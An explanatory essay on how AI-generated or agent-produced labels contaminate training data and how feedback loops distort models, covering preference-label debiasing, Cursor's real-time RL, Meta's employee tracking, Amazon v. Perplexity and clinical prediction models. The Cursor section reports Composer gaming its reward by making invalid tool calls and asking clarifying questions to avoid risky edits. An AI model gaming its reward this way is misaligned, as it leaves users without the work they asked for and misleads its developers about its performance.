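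Xia and colleagues assume that the developer knows which labels came from the AI. But the same arithmetic should work when the AI labels are hidden, if the developer collects new, verified human labels for a random sample of the dataset's pairs. In the example, A would win 55% of the time in the recorded labels and 40% in the verified ones. Subtracting the 15-point difference corrects the rate without identifying the AI labels. The sample has to be random and cover the kinds of replies that matter, because the method can't correct a bias that doesn't appear in the sample.

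In most of their tests, Xia and colleagues swapped 40% of the labels at random and then restored the original labels for 20% of the pairs. In a more realistic test, a small Qwen model supplied the cheap labels and a much larger one stood in for people. The two agreed on 62% of pairs. The table gives the share of cases in which an AI judge preferred the trained model's reply to a reference reply, with the models set to give fairly predictable answers:

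| Task and source of wrong labels | No correction | Debiased DPO | All labels right | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random swaps | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue, random swaps | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, weaker model's labels | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

The correction worked less well on a real model's labels than on random swaps. The second method did worse in a similar test with summaries, where it closed only about a fifth of the gap, or 71% with extra weight on the trusted labels. The gains are still useful, but no people took part in either test with real model labels, so the tests show how well a weaker model's labels can be corrected towards a stronger model's. Even without correction, the mixed labels greatly improved the dialogue model in the last row of the table, which scored 48.3% before preference training.

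Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, start from the observation that some labels are much more likely to be wrong than others. Nearly everyone can see that a reply ignored an instruction, while a choice between practical help and sympathy is less clear. Their method also needs a small set of clean labels, and uses it to estimate separate error rates for each reply. It works with labels that call a single reply good (1) or bad (0):

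1. A small network looks at each reply and estimates two error rates: how often a good reply like this one gets recorded as bad, and how often a bad one gets recorded as good.
2. The method uses these rates to turn each recorded label into an estimate of the true one. If the rates are 10% and 30%, a recorded 1 becomes 1.17 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.5. These values look odd, but they average exactly 1 for replies that are really good and 0 for those that are really bad.
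3. Training adjusts the network until the replies and their estimated labels match the clean set as closely as possible. The measure of closeness, called optimal transport, is the least total change needed to turn one collection into the other.
4. The reward model then trains on the noisy labels, with a penalty corrected by the estimated error rates.

Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected penalty is right on average if the estimated error rates are right. They kept 5% of the training data clean and corrupted labels in the rest, at rates that varied from reply to reply. On a dataset of safety ratings, the reward model explained 80% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 65% without correction and 77% with the best of the other methods. On another dataset, HelpSteer, it explained 34%, compared with less than zero without correction and 29% with the best of the other methods.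 Using a single error rate for the whole dataset lowered the HelpSteer figure to 10%, so most of the benefit came from knowing which replies were more likely to be mislabelled. Language models trained with the corrected reward model also scored higher on three safety tests.

Pan and colleagues generated the errors themselves, using another reward model to choose which labels to corrupt. Real annotators who consult chatbots may produce a different pattern of errors. A "clean" label is only one that the researchers hadn't corrupted, and one of the three datasets, UltraFeedback, already consisted of AI feedback. The method doesn't yet handle comparisons between two replies, the usual form of preference data. They chose single-reply labels because products can collect them easily from clicks and likes.

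Both corrections pull the reward model towards the trusted labels, including any errors in them. If a developer buys "verified" labels from annotators who also consult the model, the correction removes only part of the error. In the example, if the model determined 10% of the trusted labels, the corrected rate for A would be 45% instead of 40%. At 20%, the rate would be 50%, and the reward model would learn that people have no preference.

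## What happens when a product learns from what its users do?

Trusted labels are expensive and slow to collect. A company with a popular product can also train its model on what users do as they work, counting a kept edit as a good sign and an annoyed reply as a bad one. This implicit feedback is plentiful and always current, but it is evidence about users only if they produced it themselves.

### A new version every five hours

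The company behind Cursor, a coding tool, has published an unusually detailed account of how its product learns from what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer, its own coding agent, through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that scored well. SpaceX has since bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...* (December 2026).

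Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person using it is not, so Cursor also trains Composer on real sessions. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of the model, called a checkpoint. Cursor's software turns billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these sessions into rewards.
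2. Training adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.
3. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, in case something got worse.
4. If the results are good, users get the new checkpoint and the next cycle begins.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions over the same period. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and the post does not include the underlying rates or specify how long an edit had to last to count as persisting.

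Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways. One was to make invalid tool calls, such as malformed commands, on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor at first threw out any example with an invalid call, so Composer never received a negative reward for those attempts. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other exploit was harder to spot because it looked like good manners. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A simpler reward, from Cursor's autocomplete feature Tab, helps explain why this paid off. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give the example of a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing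 a suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by making no suggestion whenever *p* is below 25%. Cursor wanted this behavior from autocomplete, and the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. But when someone asks an agent to change code, it shouldn't avoid every difficult edit. Composer's editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't changed the reward.

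Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users who want their work done won't put up with it. This is probably true of crude cheating. But Cursor discovered the clarifying-question exploit through its own monitoring, so users' reactions weren't enough to stop it.

### Who kept the edit?

An edit can persist because the user read it and liked it, because the user never looked at it, or because another agent reviewed it and left it in place. For example, a developer might have Composer write a change and then ask a second agent to check the project and undo anything that looks wrong. If that agent works on the developer's machine, its decision to keep or undo the edit will look like the developer's.

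Cursor does not report this problem, and its post doesn't mention agents as reviewers. That such decisions enter the reward is an inference from what the signal measures. To see what they could do, suppose that agents decide the fate of 20% of edits and people decide the rest:

| Who decides | Edits kept, old version | Edits kept, new version |
|---|---|---|
| People (80% of edits) | 70% | 68% |
| Agents (20% of edits) | 80% | 95% |
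| Everyone, as recorded | 72.0% | 73.4% |

The recorded rate rises by 1.9%, close to the gain Cursor reported, even though people like the new version slightly less. With these invented rates, the recorded rate rises whenever agents decide more than about 12% of edits.

The example only works if agents respond very differently to the two versions. In an A/B test, both versions get the same mix of reviewers, so an agent that keeps 95% of everything can make a real gain look smaller but can't create a false one. If people's rate had risen by 2 points and the agents' rate had stayed the same, the recorded rate would have risen by 1.6 points. For a false gain, the new version must have something that leads agents, but not people, to keep more of its output, such as long comments explaining obvious code. Training could well produce this, because it rewards whatever the reviewers keep.

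Growth in the agents' share of reviews can distort comparisons over time. Suppose people keep 70% of edits and agents keep 95%. If the agents' share of reviews grows from 5% to 25% over six months, the recorded keep rate rises from 71% to 76% even though the model hasn't changed.

A second agent can also make the signal better. If it runs the project's tests and reverts any change that breaks them, a change's persistence is better evidence that the code works than if a busy developer had only glanced at it, but weaker evidence that the developer wanted the change. Dissatisfied follow-ups are also a less reliable signal when an agent sends Composer its instructions, because the agent may never express annoyance.

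At the time of the post, Composer usually got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects longer background tasks to make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result. This assumes that the user does the judging, but several hours of unattended work produces a lot to read, and it is tempting to have another agent check it first.

### Feedback from people is noisy too

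Implicit feedback is hard to use even when all of it comes from people. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chatbot conversations. LMSYS came from people who wanted to compare models, and WildChat came from users of a free chatbot who agreed to share their logs. The models mostly dated from around 2023, so probably few of the users were agents.

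The researchers read 109 conversations and marked every message in which a user reacted to the previous reply. In later turns, more than half of users' messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, such as a correction or a second attempt at the same request, and praise was rare.

Finding these messages automatically worked poorly. The researchers tried it with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Of the messages it flagged, 61% contained feedback. A newer model would probably do better. Cursor doesn't explain how it recognises a dissatisfied follow-up, so its error rate is unknown.

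Correctly identified feedback can still mislead developers. Users often praised a model for going along with a request it should have refused, and some used praise to encourage it further. A developer who rewards every reply that users praised will reward some replies that should have been refusals.

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the feedback, using only whether it was positive or negative. With the LMSYS data, Vicuna didn't improve on MT-Bench, a benchmark of short questions, and its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, which has longer, more complex requests. Mistral mostly improved.

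They also had a stronger model rewrite each criticised reply to address the complaint, then trained on the new version. For comparison, they trained on replies that the stronger model wrote from scratch, without seeing the complaint. With the WildChat data, using the complaints increased Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4. One possible reason for the drop is that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes makes it worse at following clear instructions.

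These results may be too pessimistic for coding tools, because whether an edit survived is a more concrete signal than the tone of a message. But they mean a developer can't assume that removing agents' actions from a log would leave an accurate record of what people want.

### Why it matters which policy chose the action

Learning from a log requires knowing what chose each action, as well as who responded to it. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Each version of a coding agent is a different policy.

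Developers often want to estimate from old logs how a new policy would do before they try it on users. They can do this with the inverse-propensity estimate:

estimated reward = average of (*new probability* / *old probability*) × *recorded reward*

The old probability, or propensity, is the chance that the policy that produced the log would take the recorded action in that situation. Dividing by it corrects for how often each action appears in the log. If the old policy rarely took an action that the new one would take often, each record of that action has to count several times.

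Suppose a coding agent makes a small edit in 80% of tasks and rewrites the whole function in the other 20%. Users keep 60% of the small edits and 50% of the rewrites. A new version would make small edits in 20% of tasks and rewrites in 80%, so the true share of its changes that users keep would be 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 50% = 52%.

The estimate recovers this figure from the old agent's log. In 1,000 tasks, users kept 480 of 800 small edits and 100 of 200 rewrites. Each small edit gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and each rewrite gets 0.8 / 0.2 = 4:

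(480 × 0.25 + 100 × 4) / 1,000 = 52%

Now suppose a different agent, working under the same name, handled 100 of the 1,000 tasks and chose a rewrite 80% of the time. The log then holds 740 small edits and 260 rewrites. Users keep them at the same rates as before, which makes 444 and 130. A developer who thinks the old agent did everything will use the same weights:

(444 × 0.25 + 130 × 4) / 1,000 = 63%

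Users kept 57% of all the edits in this log, so the new version looks like an improvement when it would do worse. A tenth of the records skewed the comparison this much because most of them were rewrites, and the formula counts each rewrite four times.

The developer could notice the mistake, because correct weights average about 1 and these average 1.2. Using the log's actual mix of 74% small edits and 26% rewrites brings the estimate back to 52%. But this works only because users here treat both agents' edits alike. If the second agent took on easier tasks, or reviewed its own work and kept all of it, the developer would need to know which records came from that agent.

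Cursor largely avoids the problem for its own models. It trains Tab with a method that needs actions from the policy being trained, so it releases each checkpoint and collects new data. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours when Cursor described the process. Cursor serves the model itself, so it can know which checkpoint made a suggestion. But new data doesn't show who accepted the suggestion. The inverse-propensity estimate can't correct for that either, because its weights adjust for how often each action appears and take the recorded reward as true.

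### Recording how employees use their computers

In other projects, the model learns to copy what users do. In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its US employees' work computers for a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. According to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers to capture mouse movements*, the software captures mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots in a fixed list of work apps and websites.

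In May, Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters that the list had more than 200 entries and that the software would also capture emails and direct messages sent to US staff. One employee examined the log files and concluded that they also held code changes and anything copied to the clipboard. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but didn't answer questions about the details.

Meta wants to build agents that do everyday office work. According to heise's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*, the company said that models still have trouble with features such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts and need real examples of how people use them. It promised not to use the mouse and keystroke data in performance reviews. In a leaked recording described in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*,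 Mark Zuckerberg told staff that models learn from "watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's employees were smarter on average than the contractors it could hire.

That reasoning depends on the employees doing the work themselves. But Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Reuters reported that Meta had been pushing staff to use AI tools such as Claude. An agent that operates a browser on an employee's laptop clicks on dropdown menus too, and a model trained on that session would learn from the clumsy clicking that the programme was supposed to fix. If the agent works in a command line instead, the recording may mostly show the employee waiting.

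None of the published accounts describes how Meta would exclude sessions run by an agent. Meta may have had a method, but its spokesperson didn't explain what the software leaves out. The company told employees that it would separate the data from their identities, so that it couldn't look up or delete one person's records. This may give employees some privacy, but it would make it harder to remove a session after learning that an employee had left an agent running.

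More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, and in June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes. Later that month, Meta suspended the programme after finding that people across the company could open the collected data. *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the exposed records included "full prompts and transcriptions", so some may have been employees' exchanges with AI tools.

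Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported in September that the programme was still suspended and would be optional if it returned. Meta hasn't said whether it trained any model on the recordings. A model may have learned from agents' sessions recorded as employees' work, but nobody has shown that the data contained such sessions or that a model used them.

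### What a shop can learn from clicks

Meta could ask its employees when they use an agent, but a website depends on what the visitor's browser discloses. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court over such disclosure since November 2025. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. *Tool or intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that the assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The user's browser contacts Amazon throughout.

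Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for example through the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity declined to identify the agent in its browser, Comet. In a letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of hiding the agent by "misidentifying Comet as Google Chrome". Shopifreaks' *Amazon sues Perplexity over its Comet browser* quotes Perplexity's answer that "Your AI assistant must be indistinguishable from you", because it acts with your credentials, permissions and rights.

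Perplexity has an understandable reason not to label its assistant. A label would help Amazon keep its data clean, but it would also let Amazon block the assistant, and Amazon had already told Perplexity that its AI products weren't welcome in the store. Amazon has its own commercial interest, because advertisers pay it to show ads to people.

A federal judge granted Amazon an injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but an appeals court lifted it on 4 August. The appeals court held that under the federal anti-hacking law, the user accesses Amazon's computers and Perplexity's assistant is only a tool. The ruling is narrow because it relies on Perplexity's servers never having contacted Amazon's directly, and it leaves Amazon free to enforce its terms as a contract. According to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full appeals court on 18 August to rehear the case.

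The court's answer suits a law about breaking into computers, but it would be a mistake to interpret click data that way. If a user tells the assistant to buy the cheapest AA batteries with good reviews, the assistant might open twelve product pages and order one pack. The user asked for batteries and set the criteria, but the assistant chose which pages to open and which brand to buy.

If an AI assistant opens twelve product pages on Amazon and buys one pack of batteries for a user, Amazon's log shows what the account opened and bought, but not whether the user saw the other eleven products, let alone rejected them. A recommendation system that treats those eleven as dislikes will learn how the assistant searches. The purchase is better evidence, since the user pays for the batteries and can return them, but it shows only that the brand was acceptable.

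Amazon can apparently separate some of this traffic. It noticed Comet's activity in August 2025, and its complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, describes the engineering work needed to filter out agents' ad views before billing advertisers. But Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon also alleged it couldn't distinguish Comet's activity from a human user's. Both can be true if detection takes effort and misses some visits. In that case, even a filtered click log would contain some of the assistant's choices under customers' names.

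## How does an error grow when a model's labels return as training data?

If Amazon trains its recommendations on a click log that contains a shopping assistant's choices, the new recommendations will influence what customers and assistants see next, and their clicks will enter the next log. An error can therefore return in every later round of training, but it need not grow without limit as long as people keep adding their own labels.

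Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far such an error can grow. Their example is image tagging, where some people tag their own photos and others accept the tags that a model suggests. A developer who later collects the photos from the internet gets both kinds of tag. The process has four steps:

1. The developer trains a first model on examples that people labelled.
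2. In each round, people label *m* new examples and the current model labels another *k*.
3. The developer adds all of them to the existing data and trains a new model on the whole collection.
4. The new model supplies the *k* labels for the next round.

Training treats every label the same way, as it would if a log had recorded the model's labels as human ones. The new photos always come from the same source, so only the labels can drift.

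The size of the drift depends on a property called consistent calibration, which can be defined for any average a developer might care about, such as the share of photos labelled "nurse". A training method is consistently calibrated with error *δ* if the share in the trained model's output differs from the share in its training data by at most *δ* on average, whatever the labels in that data are. If 70% of the training labels are "nurse" and the model gives that label to 72% of photos, the error is 2 percentage points. Consistent calibration differs from accuracy because a model can get the overall share right while labelling many individual photos wrongly.

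Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's share never differs from the share in human labels by more than:

((*m* + *k*) / *m*) × *δ*

With 80 human and 20 model labels per round, the factor is 100 / 80 = 1.25. With 20 human and 80 model labels, it is 5. If *δ* is 2 points, the error limits are 2.5 and 10 points. A developer who believes that people supplied all 100 labels computes a factor of 1 in both cases and expects an error of at most 2 points. A developer who knows about 20 model labels, but not about another 30 recorded under people's names, computes a factor of 1.25 when the true factor is 2.

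The limit is finite because the further the training data drift, the more new human labels correct them. Let *b* be the gap between the share in the training data and the share in human labels, and let *n* be the size of the dataset. In each round, the model's labels can widen the gap by up to *kδ*/*n*, while the new human labels narrow it by *mb*/*n*. The two cancel out when *b* = *kδ*/*m*. The next model can then add its own error of *δ*, so the limit is *kδ*/*m* + *δ*, as in the formula above. If *m* is zero, no new human labels correct the drift, and the formula gives no limit. The proof also assumes that people's labelling habits stay the same and that *δ* doesn't increase as the dataset grows.

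### Nurses and doctors

Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photos of women in healthcare that don't show whether each woman is a nurse or a doctor. Twice as many of the women are nurses as doctors, so a model that always picks the more likely label will call all of them nurses.

Suppose the developer starts with 300 such photos, 200 of them labelled "nurse", and adds 50 human and 50 model labels per round. People label two-thirds of their 50 as nurses, and the model labels all of its 50 that way. After one round, the nurse share is (200 + 33.3 + 50) / 400 = 70.8%. The table also shows what happens with other mixtures:

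| Model labels per 100 new ones | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.7% | 68.3% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| 50 | 66.7% | 70.8% | 73.3% | 79.5% | 83.3% |
| 80 | 66.7% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 87.2% | 93.3% |

The limit is the nurse share among the new labels, because the original 300 photos make up a shrinking fraction of the training data. Every new batch has that share from the first round on, so a developer who stores each batch separately could notice the jump from 66.7% to 83.3%. But the developer couldn't identify the cause from the jump alone, since it could also mean that more nurses had started posting photos.

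A model that samples its labels, calling a random two-thirds of the photos nurses, keeps the share of nurse labels at 66.7% on average. But it labels only 56% of the photos correctly (two-thirds of the nurses and one-third of the doctors), compared with 67% for a model that always chooses "nurse". A developer who selects for accuracy will therefore choose the model that makes the data drift.

The drift can look like progress if the test data come from the same source as the training data. The model that always chooses "nurse" scores 67% on human labels but 83% on the mixed ones. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes this circularity in research that used Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier. Researchers trained models on Perspective's scores, then graded those models with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled. Perspective flags African-American English too often, so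 a model that copied this error would get a better grade for it. These researchers at least knew that the labels came from a classifier.

### What happened in experiments

Taori and Hashimoto tested their bound in three settings, using models that are tiny by today's standards. In the first, a classifier sorted small pictures into classes, and half of the pictures showed dogs. The dataset started with 50,000 pictures and gained 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. The share of pictures the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved in both cases, by 1.6% and 2.4%, because the dataset had grown tenfold.

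The drift stayed well below the bound, partly because a model trained on more data has a smaller calibration error. When the researchers trained each new model on only 50,000 examples from the growing collection, the dog share rose faster and came closer to the bound. A developer who collects more data each round may therefore see little drift at first, even if many of the labels come from a model.

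The second experiment used photos of people doing things such as cooking, and the model had to label the activity and the people's gender. In activities where 60% to 80% of the human labels were female, the average was about 70%, but the first model labelled 90% as female. After 16 rounds, that share was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when it supplied half. In activities where 20% to 40% of the human labels were female, the model's share fell instead, to below 10%.

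Ordinary training on human labels added 20 points of this error, and the 16 rounds of feedback added only 5 to 7 more, so it makes sense to check the first model's calibration before looking at later models. The bound is too loose to be useful here, since a factor of 5 allows an error of 100 points and a factor of 2 allows 40, while the share can rise by only 30. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, report a related result for generated text, where gender bias grew before standard measures showed a serious loss of quality.

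In the third experiment, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completed sentences from a collection with many toxic examples. The model wrote 80% of the new completions in each of 13 rounds. Taori and Hashimoto compared two ways of choosing its words. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the likely ones, while beam search looks for the most probable sequence. They measured the share of toxic completions and the average number of quotation marks, which were common in repetitive text:

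| Method | Toxic, first model | Toxic, last model | Quotation marks, first | Quotation marks, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 14.5% | 14.5% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Beam search | 14.5% | 11.5% | 2.5 | 5.7 |

The fall in toxicity is also drift, even if it sounds welcome, because 23% of the original text was toxic and the model moved further from that rate. The rise in quotation marks under beam search exceeded the bound. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated *δ* from the first model's error, which can give too low a value, and they had no guarantee that beam search was calibrated.

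They then tried to stabilise beam search by overfitting the model, training it for so long that it nearly memorised its data. Earlier research had found that image classifiers trained this way tend to reproduce the proportions in their data, even though they always output their top choice. Training with five times as many passes through the data cut the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. But perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts new text, rose from 32 to 599, and a quarter of the model's five-token sequences also appeared in its training data, up from 11%. The result supports the explanation that sampling-like behaviour prevents drift, but overfitting is a poor method for a real product because ordinary sampling already cuts the number of quotation marks to 0.6.

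In all three experiments, every label the model produced went into the next dataset. Real users filter out many errors they can see, as the clinicians in Levy and colleagues' experiment typically did. They can't do this with the labels for the nurses and doctors, because each one looks plausible.

### How quickly new human labels correct an error

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, starts from the opposite situation. The starting data contain an error, but each model reproduces the proportions in its training data exactly and so adds no error of its own. If the developer keeps all the data, each round multiplies the remaining error by:

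1 − (*new human labels* / *all labels so far*)

Suppose a training set starts with 300 labels and gains 100 per round. After ten rounds, 32% of the original error remains if humans make 80 of the new labels each round, and 76% remains if they make only 20. A developer who believes that humans make all 100 expects 23% to remain. Hardt derives the formula behind these figures for language models that predict the next word, but the arithmetic is the same for any label.

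Under these assumptions, any steady supply of human labels eventually removes the error, so a small share is much better than none, but it may work too slowly to be useful. In the long run, the error is proportional to n^(−h), where n is the number of rounds and h is the fraction of labels that come from humans. Running ten times as many rounds removes about 37% of the remaining error when 20% of labels are human, and about 84% when 80% are.

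Without new human labels, retraining can help at first and then do harm. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) studies a linear model that repeatedly learns from its own predictions on fresh inputs. Each round removes some of the noise inherited from the original labels, but also some of the real signal. With twice as many variables as observations and a signal along a direction with 25 times the variance of the others, the error from noisy labels halves each round, while the estimated signal shrinks by about 4%. Predictions improve for a few rounds, but after many rounds the model loses what it had learned. This may be why a developer who tries model labels once sees a benefit that doesn't last.

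### Errors that good labels can't repair later

*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes how model labels do damage before anyone trains the final model. Researchers with thousands of variables often screen them first, ranking each one by how closely it is related to the labels and keeping only the highest-ranked. If the labels come from a model that learned from an earlier model's labels, the ranking gradually comes to reflect the models instead of the original outcome. If screening drops a relevant variable, the final model can't use it, even if that model trains on perfect human labels.

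Zhang and Chen prove this for a linear model in which each generation learns only from the previous one's labels. In the simplest case, with unrelated variables, each generation multiplies the average signal by the ratio of training observations to variables. With 500 observations and 1,000 variables, the signal halves each generation, leaving about 3% after five. Eventually, if the labels contain no added noise, the screening step selects variables at random. If two of the 1,000 variables matter and the step keeps 50, the chance of keeping both is then about 0.25%.

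They also tested screening on a dataset with 71 observations of vitamin B2 production and the activity of 4,088 genes. With three different ranking methods, the selected genes moved away from those that would have been selected using real labels. The final model's errors increased even when it was trained on real labels after the selection, which shows that the lost genes mattered.

Keeping real labels for half of the observations helped, as did keeping the data from all earlier generations. Keeping all the data gave the lowest final error when the final model also trained on the recycled labels, but it protected the choice of genes less reliably with one of the three ranking methods. Neither remedy is certain to work, because a fixed number of observations may be too small to reveal a weakened signal, and a larger dataset can't fix a ranking that the labels have already reversed.

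Whether keeping old data helps depends on what the data contain. In Zhang and Chen's case, the oldest data have the only real labels, so discarding them loses the signal. In Hardt's case, the oldest data contain the error and people keep supplying better labels, so a larger dataset makes correction slower. To tell which case applies, a developer needs to know which batches came from people.

Whether each training round starts from the previous model or the original one also matters. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave language models traits such as superstitious optimism, then ran rounds of preference training that always labelled the newest model's replies as preferred. The traits reliably grew when each round continued from the previous model, but mostly didn't when each round restarted from the original, even though the labels still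 favoured the newest replies. Restarting is a useful safeguard for a developer who can't identify all the model's labels, but it discards whatever the model had properly learned in between.

### Supplying the label or changing the outcome

So far, the correct label existed and a model recorded something else. A model can also change what happens, so that the record is accurate but no longer shows what would have happened without the model. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguish five kinds of loop by what a decision changes. All five can occur in lending:

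| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up | People from a group that is often refused stop applying | Some groups are missing from the data |
| Individual | The person | A loan improves someone's finances | Past unfairness becomes a real difference |
| Feature | What the lender can observe about the person | Repaying a loan raises the credit score | The score measures some people badly |
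| ML model | The data used for training or testing | The lender sees repayments only from people who got loans | Some groups are missing from the data |
| Outcome | The result itself | A high-risk customer pays more interest and so defaults | The result measures some people badly |

A model that supplies labels is part of an ML model loop, since it changes the training data. Pagan and colleagues' examples concern which cases get labeled, but their definition is broad enough to cover wrong labels. Having people relabel the same photos would fix this kind of error. In an outcome loop, rechecking the record doesn't help, because the customer really did default. The lender would need to know whether the customer would have repaid at a lower interest rate.

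Feedback loops that reinforce an error are usually called positive, and loops that counteract one are called negative. Pagan and colleagues warn that we can't infer from this whether a system will settle down. The loop in the nurse example reinforces an error but settles at 83.3%, which is still wrong. Feedback can also reduce bias. In Pagan and colleagues' simulation, a recommender system had underestimated one group's interest in a video, and new clicks gradually corrected the estimate.

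Hardt shows that a model can strongly influence outcomes without spoiling a ranking. Suppose a video's watch time equals its own appeal plus half of its predicted watch time, because the site promotes videos with high predictions. For a video with an appeal of 10 minutes, the prediction settles at 20 minutes, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If this holds for every video, all predictions are double the appeal, so the order stays right. But promotion may help some videos more than others. If it adds 20% of the prediction for a video with an appeal of 10 minutes and 50% for one with an appeal of 8, the predictions settle at 12.5 and 16 minutes, and the less appealing video ranks first.

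### When successful treatment makes a good model look wrong

Hospitals use prediction models because they want to change the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns when a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the blood pressure never falls, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

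Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop low blood pressure without extra treatment. Treatment prevents half of these cases, so 30 remain. The share of correct warnings appears to fall from 60% to 30%, and would appear to fall further with a more effective treatment, even though the model is as good as before.

Retraining on these records could hurt patients. A new model would learn that the same warning signs carry a 30% risk of low blood pressure. If the hospital issues warnings only above 50%, the warnings would stop for these patients, and 60 of the next 100 would develop low blood pressure. Training on those 100 patients would bring the warnings back, and the cycle could repeat. Although this loop never settles, it is technically negative feedback because it counteracts the prediction.

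In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how large the distortion can be. The model itself didn't change, but when its warnings raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, the observed share of correct warnings was off by about 65% of its true value. Sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model catches, was off by about 40%.

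Their correction first estimates how much the model changed the overall rate of bad outcomes:

model's effect = (*treatment effect* × *share treated*) after introduction − the same product before it

It then adjusts the observed share of correct warnings:

corrected share = *observed share* − (*model's effect* / *share of patients flagged*)

In the sepsis example, nobody got the extra treatment before, and 10% of patients get it now. It lowers their risk by 30 percentage points on average, so the model's effect is −0.3 × 0.1 = −0.03. The corrected share is 0.30 + 0.03 / 0.10 = 60%, which is the right answer.

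The correction closely tracked the true values in simulations, but it needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect. Doctors treat sicker patients more, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients could make a helpful drug look harmful. The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its warnings, and it handles only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient.

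A randomised trial avoids most of these assumptions. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole hospitals or units to use the model or not, though such trials are slow and expensive. A hospital could also permanently hide the warnings for some patients, but that becomes hard to justify once the warnings are part of normal care. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes another approach for medical imaging, in which a language model helps supply substitute labels and experts review the doubtful cases. This makes monitoring cheaper but brings back the first kind of loop if the hospital later mistakes those labels for doctors' findings.

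Outcome loops can also make a harmful model look right. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls these loops self-fulfilling, as opposed to the self-negating kind in the sepsis example. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients die without ECMO, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. Every test against the records would confirm that prediction, even if better machines could by now have saved some of these patients.

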